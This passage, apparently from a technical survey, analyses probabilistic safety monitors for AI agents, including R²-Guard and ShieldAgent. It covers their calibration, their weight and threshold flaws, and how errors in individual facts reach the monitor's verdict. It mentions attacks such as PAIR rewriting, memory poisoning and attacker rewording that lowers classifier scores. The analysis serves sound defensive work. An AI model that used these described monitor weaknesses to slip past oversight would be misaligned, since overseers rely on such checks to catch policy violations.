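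### Rules with exceptions

Both systems use Markov logic networks, which come from statistical relational learning, a field that combines logic and probability to model objects and the relations between them. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), start from the observation that most useful rules have exceptions. "Smoking causes cancer" is false as a statement about every smoker, but it is still informative. In ordinary logic, a world that breaks a rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network, it is only less probable:

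$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here x is a possible world, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which that rule holds in x. Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their simplest example has a single rule about a single object, which for a monitor could be "if the text belongs to a harmful category, it is unsafe", with a weight of 1. Only one of the four possible worlds breaks the rule, the one in which the text is in the category but safe. That world has a probability of 1/(3e + 1), or about 0.11, and each of the others has about 0.30. A text in the category is therefore unsafe with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and any other text with probability 0.5. Before the monitor examines a text, the probability that it is unsafe is about 0.59.

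Richardson and Domingos recommend giving each predicate its own weight to represent how often it is true. For an agent that rarely breaks its policy, "unsafe" would need a large negative weight.

A weight is the log odds between a world in which the rule holds and one in which it doesn't, if everything else stays the same, which is usually impossible when rules share facts. Suppose both email rules have a weight of 1. If the network contained only the rule about confidential files, sending such a file outside the company would be a violation with probability 0.73. Adding the rule about credentials raises this to 0.80, because the file may contain credentials too. A developer therefore can't choose a weight by looking at one rule alone.

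One advantage of weighted rules is that a Markov logic network can still give useful results when a policy contradicts itself, whereas in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every possible conclusion. Richardson and Domingos merged four volunteers' rules about a university department into 96 formulas, and could still use them even though they turned out to contradict each other. The networks can also describe mutual influence, such as files in the same folder tending to be equally confidential.

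### One rule and two scores

R²-Guard adds a neural model's scores to such a network. Its classifiers estimate the probability that a text belongs to each harmful category, such as self-harm, and the probability that it is unsafe overall. Direct rules link a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and indirect rules link categories to each other ("self-harm instructions imply self-harm"). Kang and Li score each possible world μ with a factor function:

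$$F(\mu) = \prod_i p_i^{\mu_i}(1-p_i)^{1-\mu_i}\;\cdot\;\exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\,[\text{rule } j \text{ holds in } \mu]\Big)$$

The product is the probability of the world according to the classifiers, if their judgments are independent. The exponential increases it for every rule that holds. The final probability is the total score of the unsafe worlds divided by the total score of all worlds.

Take the rule "category implies unsafe" with a weight of 1, a category score of 0.6 and a direct score of 0.48 for "unsafe":

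| Category | Unsafe | Classifiers' probability | Rule factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | e | 0.783 |
| yes | no | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | 1 | 0.312 |
| no | yes | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 | e | 0.522 |
| no | no | 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 | e | 0.565 |

The unsafe worlds account for 1.305 of the total weight of 2.182, so the probability that the action is unsafe rises from 0.48 to about 0.60. The probability of the category falls from 0.60 to 0.50 because the category applies in the only world with a lower factor.

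For a single rule of this kind, the calculation simplifies to

$$\text{new odds of unsafe} = \frac{\text{old odds}}{1 - p_{\text{category}}\,(1-e^{-w})}$$

A rule with a positive weight can raise the probability but never lower it, because a positive weight keeps the denominator at or below 1. Even a category score of 0.01 raises the probability slightly. The same is true of a network with many direct and indirect rules, as long as the direct rules have positive weights.

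If the direct score is already calibrated, its average over many texts equals the share of those texts that are unsafe. The network raises every score that is not already 0 or 1, so its average output is higher than that share, and the output can't be calibrated. Such rules can improve calibration only if the direct scores are too low to begin with.

The formula also gives a different answer from ProbLog for the email. If there is no direct score for "violation", so that the monitor enters 0.5, and both email rules have unlimited weight, the result is 1/(1 + 0.54), or about 0.65, instead of 0.46. The answers differ because an implication doesn't constrain cases where its condition is false. If the recipient is internal, ProbLog's closed-world assumption gives a violation probability of 0, while the weighted version stays at 0.5. To get 0.46, the developer has to write that there is a violation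 *if and only if* one of the two conditions holds.

### When would 0.60 be the right answer?

Whether the rise from 0.48 to 0.60 is correct depends on what the two scores mean and how common unsafe texts are. Suppose 1,000 texts divide up like this:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| In the category | 8 | 2 |
| Not in the category | 12 | 978 |

The same pair of scores can then lead to very different probabilities:

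| What the scores mean | Probability of unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both calibrated, based on the same evidence | 0.48 |
| Both calibrated, based on separate evidence | 0.98 |
| Strength of evidence only, without base rates | 0.02 |

If both classifiers react to the same phrase, the direct score adds no information. A category probability of 0.6 already implies that the text is unsafe with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.012, or about 0.48. Raising this to 0.60 because of the direct score would count the phrase twice. *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems* calls this "double counting" and shows that multiplying calibrated scores is correct when they are independent given the right answer and the calculation divides out the base rate.

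If the evidence is separate, the rise is much too small. Only 1% of the texts are in the category, so a calibrated score of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the category by about 149. A calibrated 0.48 multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 45. Together, the two signals give a probability of 0.98.

The scores could also express only how strongly the text counts for or against a category, with the network supplying the base rates. A score of 0.6 then multiplies the odds of the category by just 1.5, and a score of 0.48 slightly lowers the odds of "unsafe". Because so few texts are unsafe, the resulting probability is about 0.02.

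*Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) separates two of these meanings. Virtual evidence gives the likelihood of an unreliable observation under each possible state. Soft evidence is a revised probability that replaces the old one. According to *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018), there is no widely accepted way to update on soft evidence.

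R²-Guard's factor function treats the scores as virtual evidence and takes the base rates from the rule weights. The answer of 0.60 is therefore correct if the classifiers' errors are independent and the single rule describes the texts accurately. But the rule would be accurate only if 59% of all texts were unsafe, including half of the texts outside the category. If both classifiers returned an uninformative 0.5, the output would still be 0.59.

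### More objects, different probabilities

Weights have another problem when a rule applies to a varying number of objects. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, consider rules of the form "P(x, y) implies Q(x)" and point out that adding more objects y pushes the probability of Q(x) to an extreme. "If an attached file is confidential, the email is unsafe" has this form. With n attachments and no evidence about any of them, the network gives

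$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1+e^{-w}}{2}\right)^{n}}$$

Mittal and colleagues' solution is to divide the weight by the number of connections, which here is the number of attachments. For a weight of 1, the results are:

| Attachments | Ordinary weight | Divided weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.62 |

A weight that worked well for emails with one attachment would thus make an email with 20 unexamined attachments almost certainly unsafe. Dividing the weight prevents this, but it also lets harmless files lower the probability that an email is unsafe. This is a problem for a safety policy, because harmless files don't make leaking a confidential one any less serious. Suppose exactly one of 20 files is known to be confidential. The email is unsafe with probability 0.73 under the ordinary weight, but only 0.51 under the divided weight.

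Mittal and colleagues tested their method on simulated groups of friends, some of whom smoke. They learned the weights from groups of 20 to 100 people and made predictions for groups of 50 to 1,000. In large groups, accuracy, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, dropped drastically for ordinary Markov logic networks but much less for the scaled version.

*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks* (2021) traces this problem back to work from 1998 and shows that scaling keeps the weights meaningful in relational logistic regression, a related type of model. There is no general solution for Markov logic networks. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, notes that learned weights can lose their meaning when the number of objects is large enough. Koponen also proves that the probability that a rule holds everywhere approaches 1 as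 its weight grows, but that for certain rules with a fixed weight, however large, this probability approaches 0 as the number of objects grows.

*Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies simple networks with one property and one relation. As the number of objects grows, the weights determine which of three things happens: the probability of every statement approaches 0 or 1, every probability settles but some settle between 0 and 1, or some probability never settles. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the outcome. Dividing the weights by the number of objects makes every probability approach 0 or 1, whatever the weights were. These results are about limits, so they don't predict what happens with 20 attachments, but they make a simple correction that always works seem unlikely.

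The safest option is a model whose predictions about some objects don't depend on how many others exist. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, call this property projectivity. In their example, predictions about the 100 members of a Facebook group shouldn't change just because Facebook gains 1,000 users elsewhere. They prove that a Markov logic network is projective if all the predicates in each rule refer to exactly the same objects. The attachment rule doesn't meet this condition, since "confidential" refers to a file and "unsafe" to an email.

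The corresponding ProbLog rule doesn't meet Jaeger and Schulte's condition for ProbLog either, and its violation probability also rises with each attachment. That rise is correct if each attachment adds a real chance of a leak. In ProbLog, adding attachments doesn't change the probability that the original file is confidential, but in the Markov logic network, adding 19 unexamined attachments raises it from 0.41 to 0.50, although the monitor has no new information about that file.

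R²-Guard avoids most of this because its network covers a fixed list of categories instead of a varying number of objects. But adding categories has a similar effect. With direct rules of weight 1, eight new categories scored at 0.1 each would raise an existing score of 0.30 to 0.42. When Kang and Li tested the system with new categories, they measured only how well it ranked the texts.

### Probabilistic soft logic and degrees of truth

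Exact calculation in a Markov logic network has the same worst-case difficulty as weighted model counting. Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) is a faster alternative, in which a statement can be partly true. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, give every statement a value between 0 and 1 and combine the values with the operators of Łukasiewicz logic:

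$$x \wedge y = \max(x+y-1,\,0), \qquad x \vee y = \min(x+y,\,1)$$

The values can look like probabilities but, unlike probabilities, they can change when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. If we enter the email's three probabilities as truth values, "external and confidential" becomes 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, and "external and credentials" becomes 0.1. Joining the two with "or" gives the whole policy 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The equivalent wording "external, and confidential or credentials" gives 0.5, because "confidential or credentials" reaches the maximum of 1. The probability is 0.46 under either wording.

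PSL then looks for the most probable combination of truth values, rather than calculating how probable each statement is. Suppose a rule with weight 2 favours "safe" and another with weight 1 favours "unsafe". In its basic form, PSL gives "unsafe" a value of exactly 0, so the result doesn't show that the rules disagreed. A Markov logic network with the same two rules would give "unsafe" a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. PSL also has a squared version, which gives a compromise value, here 1/3. This is more informative, but it still only balances the weights and doesn't estimate how often such cases are unsafe.

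Bach and colleagues leave the interpretation of truth values to the application, and mention that they could be degrees of belief, confidences or rankings. The method's advantage is speed, because finding the best combination of values is a convex optimisation problem that remains manageable for very large datasets. A monitor could use the method to rank suspicious actions, but it would need further evidence before treating a truth value as the probability of a violation.

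### R²-Guard's circuit and its results

R²-Guard's full network has to consider 2ⁿ worlds for n variables. Kang and Li therefore also built a faster version, which they describe as a probabilistic circuit. It works as follows:

1. Draw a graph of the categories, with an arrow for each rule that links two of them.
2. Divide the graph into clusters of closely linked categories.
3. Apply a small Markov logic network to the first cluster and the "unsafe" variable.
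4. Pass the new probability of "unsafe" to the next cluster, and continue until the last one.

With 12 categories, the full network has 8,192 worlds. Splitting the categories into three clusters of four reduces this to 32 worlds per cluster, or 96 in total. The clustered version is a chain of small Markov logic networks, not a circuit compiled from the whole set of rules. It gives the same answer as the full network if no rule links two clusters, but it drops any rule that does. Dropped rules may explain why an example prompt with a direct score of 0.48 gets 0.63 from the full network and 0.65 from the chain.

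Kang and Li tested both versions on six sets of safe and unsafe prompts. The most useful comparison is with an ensemble that takes the highest score from the same classifiers, because it isolates the effect of the rules.

| System | Average AUPRC | Reasoning time | Total time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | – | 1.34 s |
| Ensemble | 0.816 | – | 1.34 s |
| R²-Guard, full network | 0.869 | 0.112 s | 1.45 s |
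| R²-Guard, chain | 0.869 | 0.006 s | 1.35 s |

The chain takes about 6% of the full network's reasoning time, but this reduces the total time by just 7% because the classifiers take up most of it. The improvement in AUPRC over the ensemble was largest on TwinSafety, Kang and Li's set of difficult prompts (from 0.653 to 0.757 with the chain), and smaller on ToxicChat (from 0.882 to 0.909). These are good results for ranking, but they don't show whether 60% of the prompts scored 0.60 are unsafe.

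The tests against jailbreak attacks are harder to interpret because every prompt in them was unsafe. Kang and Li measured how many prompts scored above 0.5. Averaged over eight attacks, the full network detected 86% and the ensemble 67%. But any method that raised all scores, including those of harmless prompts, would do better on this test. The full network's advantage was small against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the prompt (58% compared with 56%). Kang and Li point out that such rewriting can make a prompt less harmful, for example by replacing a gun with a water gun.

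### Learning the weights from simulated scores

Whether there is any reason to expect calibration depends on how the weights are learned. Richardson and Domingos describe standard maximum-likelihood learning, in which the program adjusts each weight until the expected number of cases where its rule holds equals the number in the data. If "unsafe" has its own weight, this makes its average probability match its frequency in the training data. Exact learning is usually too slow, so they use an approximation called pseudo-likelihood.

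Kang and Li offer two ways to learn R²-Guard's weights. "Real learning" uses texts with human labels. "Pseudo-learning" needs no texts at all:

1. Draw a random score between 0 and 1 for each category.
2. Discard combinations that conflict with an indirect rule, such as a high score for "self-harm instructions" and a low score for "self-harm".
3. Label the example unsafe if any category's score is above 0.5, and safe otherwise.
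4. Choose the weights that best predict these labels.

The loss function in step 4, binary cross-entropy, normally rewards calibrated probabilities, but here it rewards agreement with an artificial label. That label is always "unsafe" if any category scores 0.51 and always "safe" if all score 0.49. If the classifiers were calibrated and only one category had a noticeable score, about half of the texts with a score of 0.51 should be unsafe. Pseudo-learning instead trains the network to treat all such texts as certainly unsafe.

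The simulated examples also have an unrealistic base rate. With five unrelated categories, the chance that at least one random score is above 0.5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, so 97% of the examples would be unsafe, which is far higher than the share among an agent's ordinary actions.

Pseudo-learning ranked texts about as well as real learning on the two datasets for which Kang and Li compared them. The weights from real learning also had a correlation of 0.80 with how strongly the categories were related. Both results suggest that the rules reflect real relationships between the categories. But only real learning uses information about how often texts are unsafe, and Kang and Li did not report whether its scores were better calibrated. A developer who wants to use R²-Guard's output as a probability would have to recalibrate it on labelled cases.

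### ShieldAgent and the safer of two worlds

ShieldAgent applies weighted rules to an agent's actions. It uses GPT-4o to extract the rules from policy documents such as the EU AI Act and the handbook of the software company GitLab. One rule is that an agent must not delete confidential data without the user's authorisation. The language model then repeatedly makes vague rules more specific and merges duplicates, and human experts can review the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by action, so when the agent tries to delete something, the system only has to check the rules about deletion. Chen and colleagues call each group a rule circuit.

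When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent proceeds in four steps:

1. It retrieves the circuit for that action.
2. It plans how to check each predicate, using searches of the agent's history, yes-or-no questions to a model, and moderation tools.
3. It sets every predicate to true or false and checks which rules the action breaks.
4. It compares the world in which the agent takes the action with the world in which it doesn't.

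In step 4, each of the two worlds gets a probability from a Markov logic network:

$$P(\text{world}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\,[\text{rule } r \text{ holds}]\Big)$$

ShieldAgent allows the action if P(taken) − P(not taken) is at least ε, a threshold the user can set. Chen and colleagues use this difference because the absolute probability of a world is "usually unstable", so comparing it with a fixed threshold could cause many false alarms. Using the difference avoids part of this problem, because its sign doesn't depend on Z.

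Suppose the deletion rule has a weight of 2, the data is confidential and the user hasn't authorised the deletion. If we consider only the world where the agent deletes the data and the world where it doesn't, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12, and the second has 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent blocks the action. If the data isn't confidential, the rule holds in both worlds, and each has a probability of 0.5. This number is therefore not the probability that the action is safe, since a deletion that fully complies with the rule gets only 0.5.

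Chen and colleagues suggest a higher threshold ε for more critical uses, but if a circuit contains only prohibitions, any ε above 0 would block every action. A prohibition can never make taking an action more probable than not taking it, so the difference between the two probabilities is never above 0.

### Where ShieldAgent loses the uncertainty

Setting each predicate to true or false removes the neural model's uncertainty before the network is used, as SCOPE's yes-or-no answers do. The remaining weights describe how important the rules are, not the monitor's uncertainty about the facts.

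This also defeats part of the design. Besides rules about actions, ShieldAgent has "physical rules", such as "private data is red data" (red is GitLab's label for its most sensitive information). Chen and colleagues expect these rules to help when the system gets a predicate wrong. This could work if the predicates were uncertain, because strong evidence that data is private would raise the probability that it is red. But after step 3, a physical rule either holds in both worlds or fails in both, so it contributes the same amount to each and can't change which is more probable.

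Training discards more information. The weights minimise a hinge loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; -y\,[P(\text{taken}) - P(\text{not taken})]\big)$$

Here y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. The loss is zero whenever the difference has the right sign, whatever its size. The forbidden deletion has a probability of 0.475 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.00005 with a weight of 10. Both give a loss of zero, so training does not favor the more accurate probability. The loss is also zero if every weight is zero, although ShieldAgent would then allow every action at ε = 0.

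### What the ShieldAgent benchmark measures

Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench, with 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent in six environments, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. Half the runs are safe. In the unsafe half, an attack made the agent break a policy, either by planting misleading examples in its memory ("agent-based") or by manipulating the web page ("environment-based"). Human annotators checked the labels and the list of broken rules.

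The table shows the accuracy and false-positive rate for each type of attack, with the agent-based result first.

| Monitor | Accuracy | False positives | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 62.3 / 58.7 |
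| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 31.1 / 33.8 |

ShieldAgent was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative for each type of attack, which is less than the 11.3% in the paper's abstract. It also identified about 90% of the broken rules, which helps anyone reviewing a blocked action. The paper does not test the weighted rules on their own, so the gain could equally come from better rule extraction, the tools for checking predicates, or the specially trained models behind them.

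Accuracy, like F1, doesn't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated. The equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs also make the verdicts look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If the agent-based test has the same balance, ShieldAgent's 90.4% accuracy and 5.6% false positive rate mean that it caught about 86% of the unsafe runs and that 94% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and these error rates stayed the same, about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

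Chen and colleagues also let ShieldAgent monitor a working agent and give it feedback. Among the tasks that the agent completed on GitLab, the share that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% with ShieldAgent, compared with 36.1% with GuardAgent. Even with ShieldAgent, about half of the completed tasks broke a rule.

### Weighted rules in newer monitors

Several newer monitors don't weight their rules. PL-Guard treats the facts as uncertain and the rules as certain, the reverse of ShieldAgent. Others use only fixed rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* lists systems such as AgentSpec, which restricts the order of tool calls, and Progent, which controls an agent's privileges. *MENTOR* (2026) compares monitors by what they can enforce, including event order and obligations that the agent must fulfil before it ends a task. It also considers whether a monitor decides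 without a language model as judge.

A monitor with fixed rules can be much faster than ShieldAgent, which takes half a minute. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a written policy in a median of 53 milliseconds and signs a record of the decision. It also describes Pro2Guard, which produces a probability without weighted rules. Pro2Guard models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and calculates the chance that the agent will reach an unsafe state. A developer can test that probability by counting how often such runs become unsafe, but can't test ShieldAgent's difference between two worlds this way, because it doesn't correspond to any event that a developer could count.

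## How do errors about individual facts reach the verdict?

A monitor's violation probability can be wrong even if its probabilities for individual facts are all calibrated. If some of those probabilities aren't calibrated, the rules determine how much of the error reaches the verdict.

### Calibrated facts, uncalibrated verdict

Suppose a monitor gives both "the recipient is external" and "the file is confidential" a probability of 0.5 for every email. Over 1,000 emails, each of the two is true 500 times, so both are perfectly calibrated. ProbLog multiplies them and gives every email a 0.25 probability of sending a confidential file outside the company, which amounts to 250 such emails. The real number depends on which files people send where:

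| What employees do | Confidential files sent outside | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Send confidential files only to colleagues | 0 | 0% |
| Choose recipients without regard to confidentiality | 250 | 25% |
| Send confidential files only to outside lawyers | 500 | 50% |

Each fact is equally well calibrated in all three cases, so testing the predicates one at a time can't reveal which case applies.

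The error comes from the multiplications, which rely on independence. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. This is weaker than being right at every score, but it shows which operations are safe. If the predictions for "confidential" add up correctly, so do those for "not confidential". Predictions for two events that can never occur together can also be added, because their totals combine. The additions in a deterministic circuit are safe because they only combine cases that exclude each other.

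Facts can be dependent because they tend to occur together, as when files with passwords are usually confidential. The neural model can also misjudge two facts for the same reason. For example, a blurry scan may hide both a password and a "confidential" stamp. *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about sequences of events, notes that many probabilistic rule systems need independent inputs to compute correct probabilities. Its example of dependent inputs is two constraints that share variables. "Confidential" and "contains credentials" are similar because both describe the same file.

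*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that independence is a modelling choice and that a developer can add rules to describe a dependence. Before adding them, the developer has to find the dependence by labelling both facts for the same emails and comparing the product of their probabilities with how often both are true. With 1,000 labelled emails, the standard error of a 25% share is 1.4 percentage points, so this test would easily distinguish the three cases in the table.

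### How much each fact matters

Even if the facts are independent, their probabilities can be wrong. Let e, c and k be the probabilities of "external", "confidential" and "credentials". The violation probability is

$$V = e\,\big(c + (1-c)\,k\big)$$

If two of the three stay fixed, V is a linear function of the third. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) gives the slope for any such network. When the facts are independent, the slope is the violation probability if the fact is certainly true minus the violation probability if it is certainly false.

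| Fact | Current probability | V if true | V if false | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Confidential | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credentials | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Correcting the probability of "external" from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the violation probability by 0.1 × 0.92, from 0.46 to 0.552. A monitor that blocks emails above 0.5 would then block this one. Correcting an error of the same size in "confidential" raises the violation probability only to 0.48, and in "credentials" only to 0.47.

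The table also shows which mistakes can't change the decision. Even if the file is certainly confidential, the violation probability is 0.50, which is not above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor blocks the email, and a mistake about only one of the two file predicates would not reverse that, because the violation probability stays at 0.30 or more. The fact about the recipient matters most at both thresholds, and it is also the one that can be settled with an address list.

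The monitor can get every slope from the second, downward pass through the compiled circuit, which *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) also uses for this purpose. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, shows that computing all the slopes together takes time proportional to the size of the formula. For the email it works like this:

1. The upward pass computes (1 − c)k = 0.12, then c + 0.12 = 0.92, then 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46.
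2. The downward pass starts at the result with a slope of 1. At a multiplication, the slope for each input is the current slope times the other inputs. This gives 0.92 for "external" and 0.5 for the sum.
3. At an addition, every input keeps the current slope. "Confidential" and the product (1 − c)k both get 0.5.
4. Within that product, "credentials" gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and "not confidential" gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
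5. Raising "confidential" lowers "not confidential" by the same amount, so the total slope for "confidential" is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20.

For a policy with 100 facts, the monitor can get all 100 slopes with roughly as much compute as evaluating the circuit a second time. It could use them to decide which fact to send to a stronger model or a person.

Each slope describes the effect of a single error. If "external" should be 0.6 and "confidential" 0.9, the two slopes together give 0.572, but the correct value is 0.576. The difference of 0.004 comes from the interaction between the two errors. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, include such interactions in the calculation, but the work grows with every additional set of probabilities that may change. If a developer already knows which corrected values to try, evaluating the circuit again is simpler.

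### When a small error becomes a large one

In the email example, the verdict's error is never larger than the error in the fact. This holds for any policy with independent facts, because the slope of the verdict's probability with respect to a fact's probability is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. This limit no longer holds when the monitor updates on evidence.

Suppose attackers use prompt injection to take control of 1% of an agent's runs. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 1% of the others. After an alarm, the probability that an attacker controls the run is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 0.48. If attackers actually control 2% of runs, that probability is about 0.65, so an error of 0.01 in the assumed share causes an error of about 0.17 in the result.

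Chan and Darwiche found the same effect in a small model of a fire alarm. Given a report of people leaving the building and no smoke, the model gave a probability of 0.50 that somebody had tampered with the alarm. Changing the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raised that result to 0.65. For many of the model's other probabilities, no value would have raised it that far. Chan and Darwiche conclude that an output is most sensitive to an input when the input is near 0 or 1 and the output is near the middle of the range. Monitors will often be in this position, because attacks and leaks are rare and the difficult decisions are near the threshold.

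### Chan and Darwiche's bound

There is still a limit on how much the output can change, but it applies to log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Chan and Darwiche prove that if one true-or-false input changes, the log-odds of any result change by at most as much as the log-odds of that input. For several independent facts, Chan and Darwiche add up the changes:

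$$\big|\Delta \operatorname{log\text{-}odds}(V)\big| \;\le\; \sum_i \big|\Delta \operatorname{log\text{-}odds}(p_i)\big|$$

When "external" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its log-odds rise from 0 to 0.41. The violation probability rises from 0.46 to 0.552, an increase of 0.37 in log-odds, which is within the bound but close to it.

The bound is much looser if all three facts are wrong:

| Fact | Stated | Correct | Odds multiplied by | Change in log-odds |
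|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Confidential | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Credentials | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| All three | | | 5.25 | 1.66 |

The correct violation probability is 0.582, a change of only 0.49 in log-odds. The bound allows anything between 0.14 and 0.82.

Even a loose bound on the errors can be enough to make a decision. Lowering the violation probability from 0.46 to a threshold of 0.1 would require dividing the odds by 7.7. If the errors multiply or divide the odds by at most 5.25 in total, the monitor can block the email without knowing the exact errors. With a threshold of 0.5, a factor of 1.17 is enough to change the decision, so the same bound can't rule out a wrong one.

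A monitor with a compiled circuit can often compute a tighter range. The email policy has no exceptions, so raising any of the three probabilities can only raise V. The monitor can therefore find the range of V by evaluating the circuit twice, once with every fact at its highest plausible probability and once with every fact at its lowest. For the errors in the table, in either direction, the range is 0.33 to 0.58. Chan and Darwiche's bound, however, requires no knowledge of the rules and also applies to results that depend on evidence.

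The bound is least helpful with overconfident models. If a guard model outputs 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.9, the odds are wrong by a factor of 11, and if it outputs exactly 1, the factor is infinite.

Nor does the sum over facts cover dependence between them, because the facts' own probabilities can be right while their combination is wrong. Chan and Darwiche have a more general measure that does cover it. It compares the probability of every possible world ω under the monitor's distribution P and the true distribution Q:

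$$D(P,Q) = \ln \max_{\omega} \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)} - \ln \min_{\omega} \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}$$

The true log-odds of any result differ from the monitor's by at most D. Suppose, as before, that 70% of confidential files and 20% of other files contain credentials. The true violation probability is then 0.42, while the monitor computes 0.46. D equals ln 6, so the bound allows any value from 0.12 to 0.84. In the example with the outside lawyers, D is infinite because the monitor gives a probability of 0.25 to a world that never occurs. The bound is therefore useful only if something already limits how strongly the facts depend on each other.

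### Facts based on a limited number of cases

A developer usually doesn't know how wrong each probability is, but may know how much evidence it rests on. A value of 0.8 from 8 labelled files is less certain than one from 98. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits*, replace each number with a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value of the probability is. If they start by treating all values as equally plausible and then observe r true cases and s false ones, the result is

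$$\text{Beta}(r+1,\; s+1), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Suppose the monitor's three probabilities come from eight labelled cases each, with four external recipients, seven confidential files and five files with credentials. The means are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, as in the original example. Cerutti and colleagues' method carries the uncertainty through the circuit in four steps:

1. For every input, record the mean, the variance and the covariances with other inputs. "Confidential" and "not confidential" always move in opposite directions by the same amount.
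2. At each addition, add the means, and combine the variances and covariances of the inputs.
3. At each multiplication, multiply the means and estimate the new variance from the slopes.
4. Fit a beta distribution to the mean and variance of the result.

For the email, the result is 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the recipient. There is about a 40% chance that the correct value is above 0.5. With 98 labelled cases for each fact and the same means, the standard deviation would be about 0.05.

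The covariances in step 1 matter because the circuit uses the same fact in more than one place. An earlier paper by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018), treated the inputs of every operation as independent. In the email circuit, an error that raises "confidential" also lowers "not confidential", so the two effects partly cancel. Ignoring this cancellation makes the variance of "confidential or credentials" about six times too large, and the standard deviation of the final result 0.16 instead of 0.14.

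The difference was larger in Cerutti and colleagues' experiments. Their main test used a standard ProbLog program about four people, in which stress and friends' influence lead to smoking, and smoking can lead to asthma. They chose true probabilities at random, estimated them from a limited number of simulated observations, and compared the actual error in the program's answers with the error each method predicted. They repeated this 1,000 times.

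| Observations | Actual error | Predicted, with covariances | Predicted, without covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.141 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.071 |

The covariances didn't make the answers more accurate, but they made the predicted errors almost exactly right. With 100 observations, the older method predicted an error twice the actual one.

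The new method can use a lot of memory, since a simple implementation stores a covariance for every pair of nodes. A circuit with a million nodes would need a trillion entries, although Cerutti and colleagues point out that a program can discard many of them as it goes. Sampling is simpler. A monitor can draw a value for each fact from its beta distribution, evaluate the circuit, and repeat this to see how much the result varies. With 100 samples, this predicted the average error about as well as the covariance method, but it needed more than 200 to estimate the uncertainty of individual answers equally well. Systems like KLay can evaluate many samples at once, so sampling is probably the more practical choice for most monitors.

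Neither method solves the problem of the outside lawyers. The covariances describe uncertainty about the probabilities of the facts, not a tendency of the facts to be true together. If the monitor has estimated from thousands of emails that each fact has a probability of 0.5, both methods give 0.25 with a tiny margin of error, even though the correct answer could be 0 or 0.5. The experiment couldn't detect this weakness because the simulated data came from the same program, with the same independent facts.

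The beta distribution also accounts only for the error from having few cases. If the labelled files are unlike the agent's real work, adding more will narrow the distribution around the wrong value. An attacker who rewords files to get low scores causes the same problem.

### Small changes to the input

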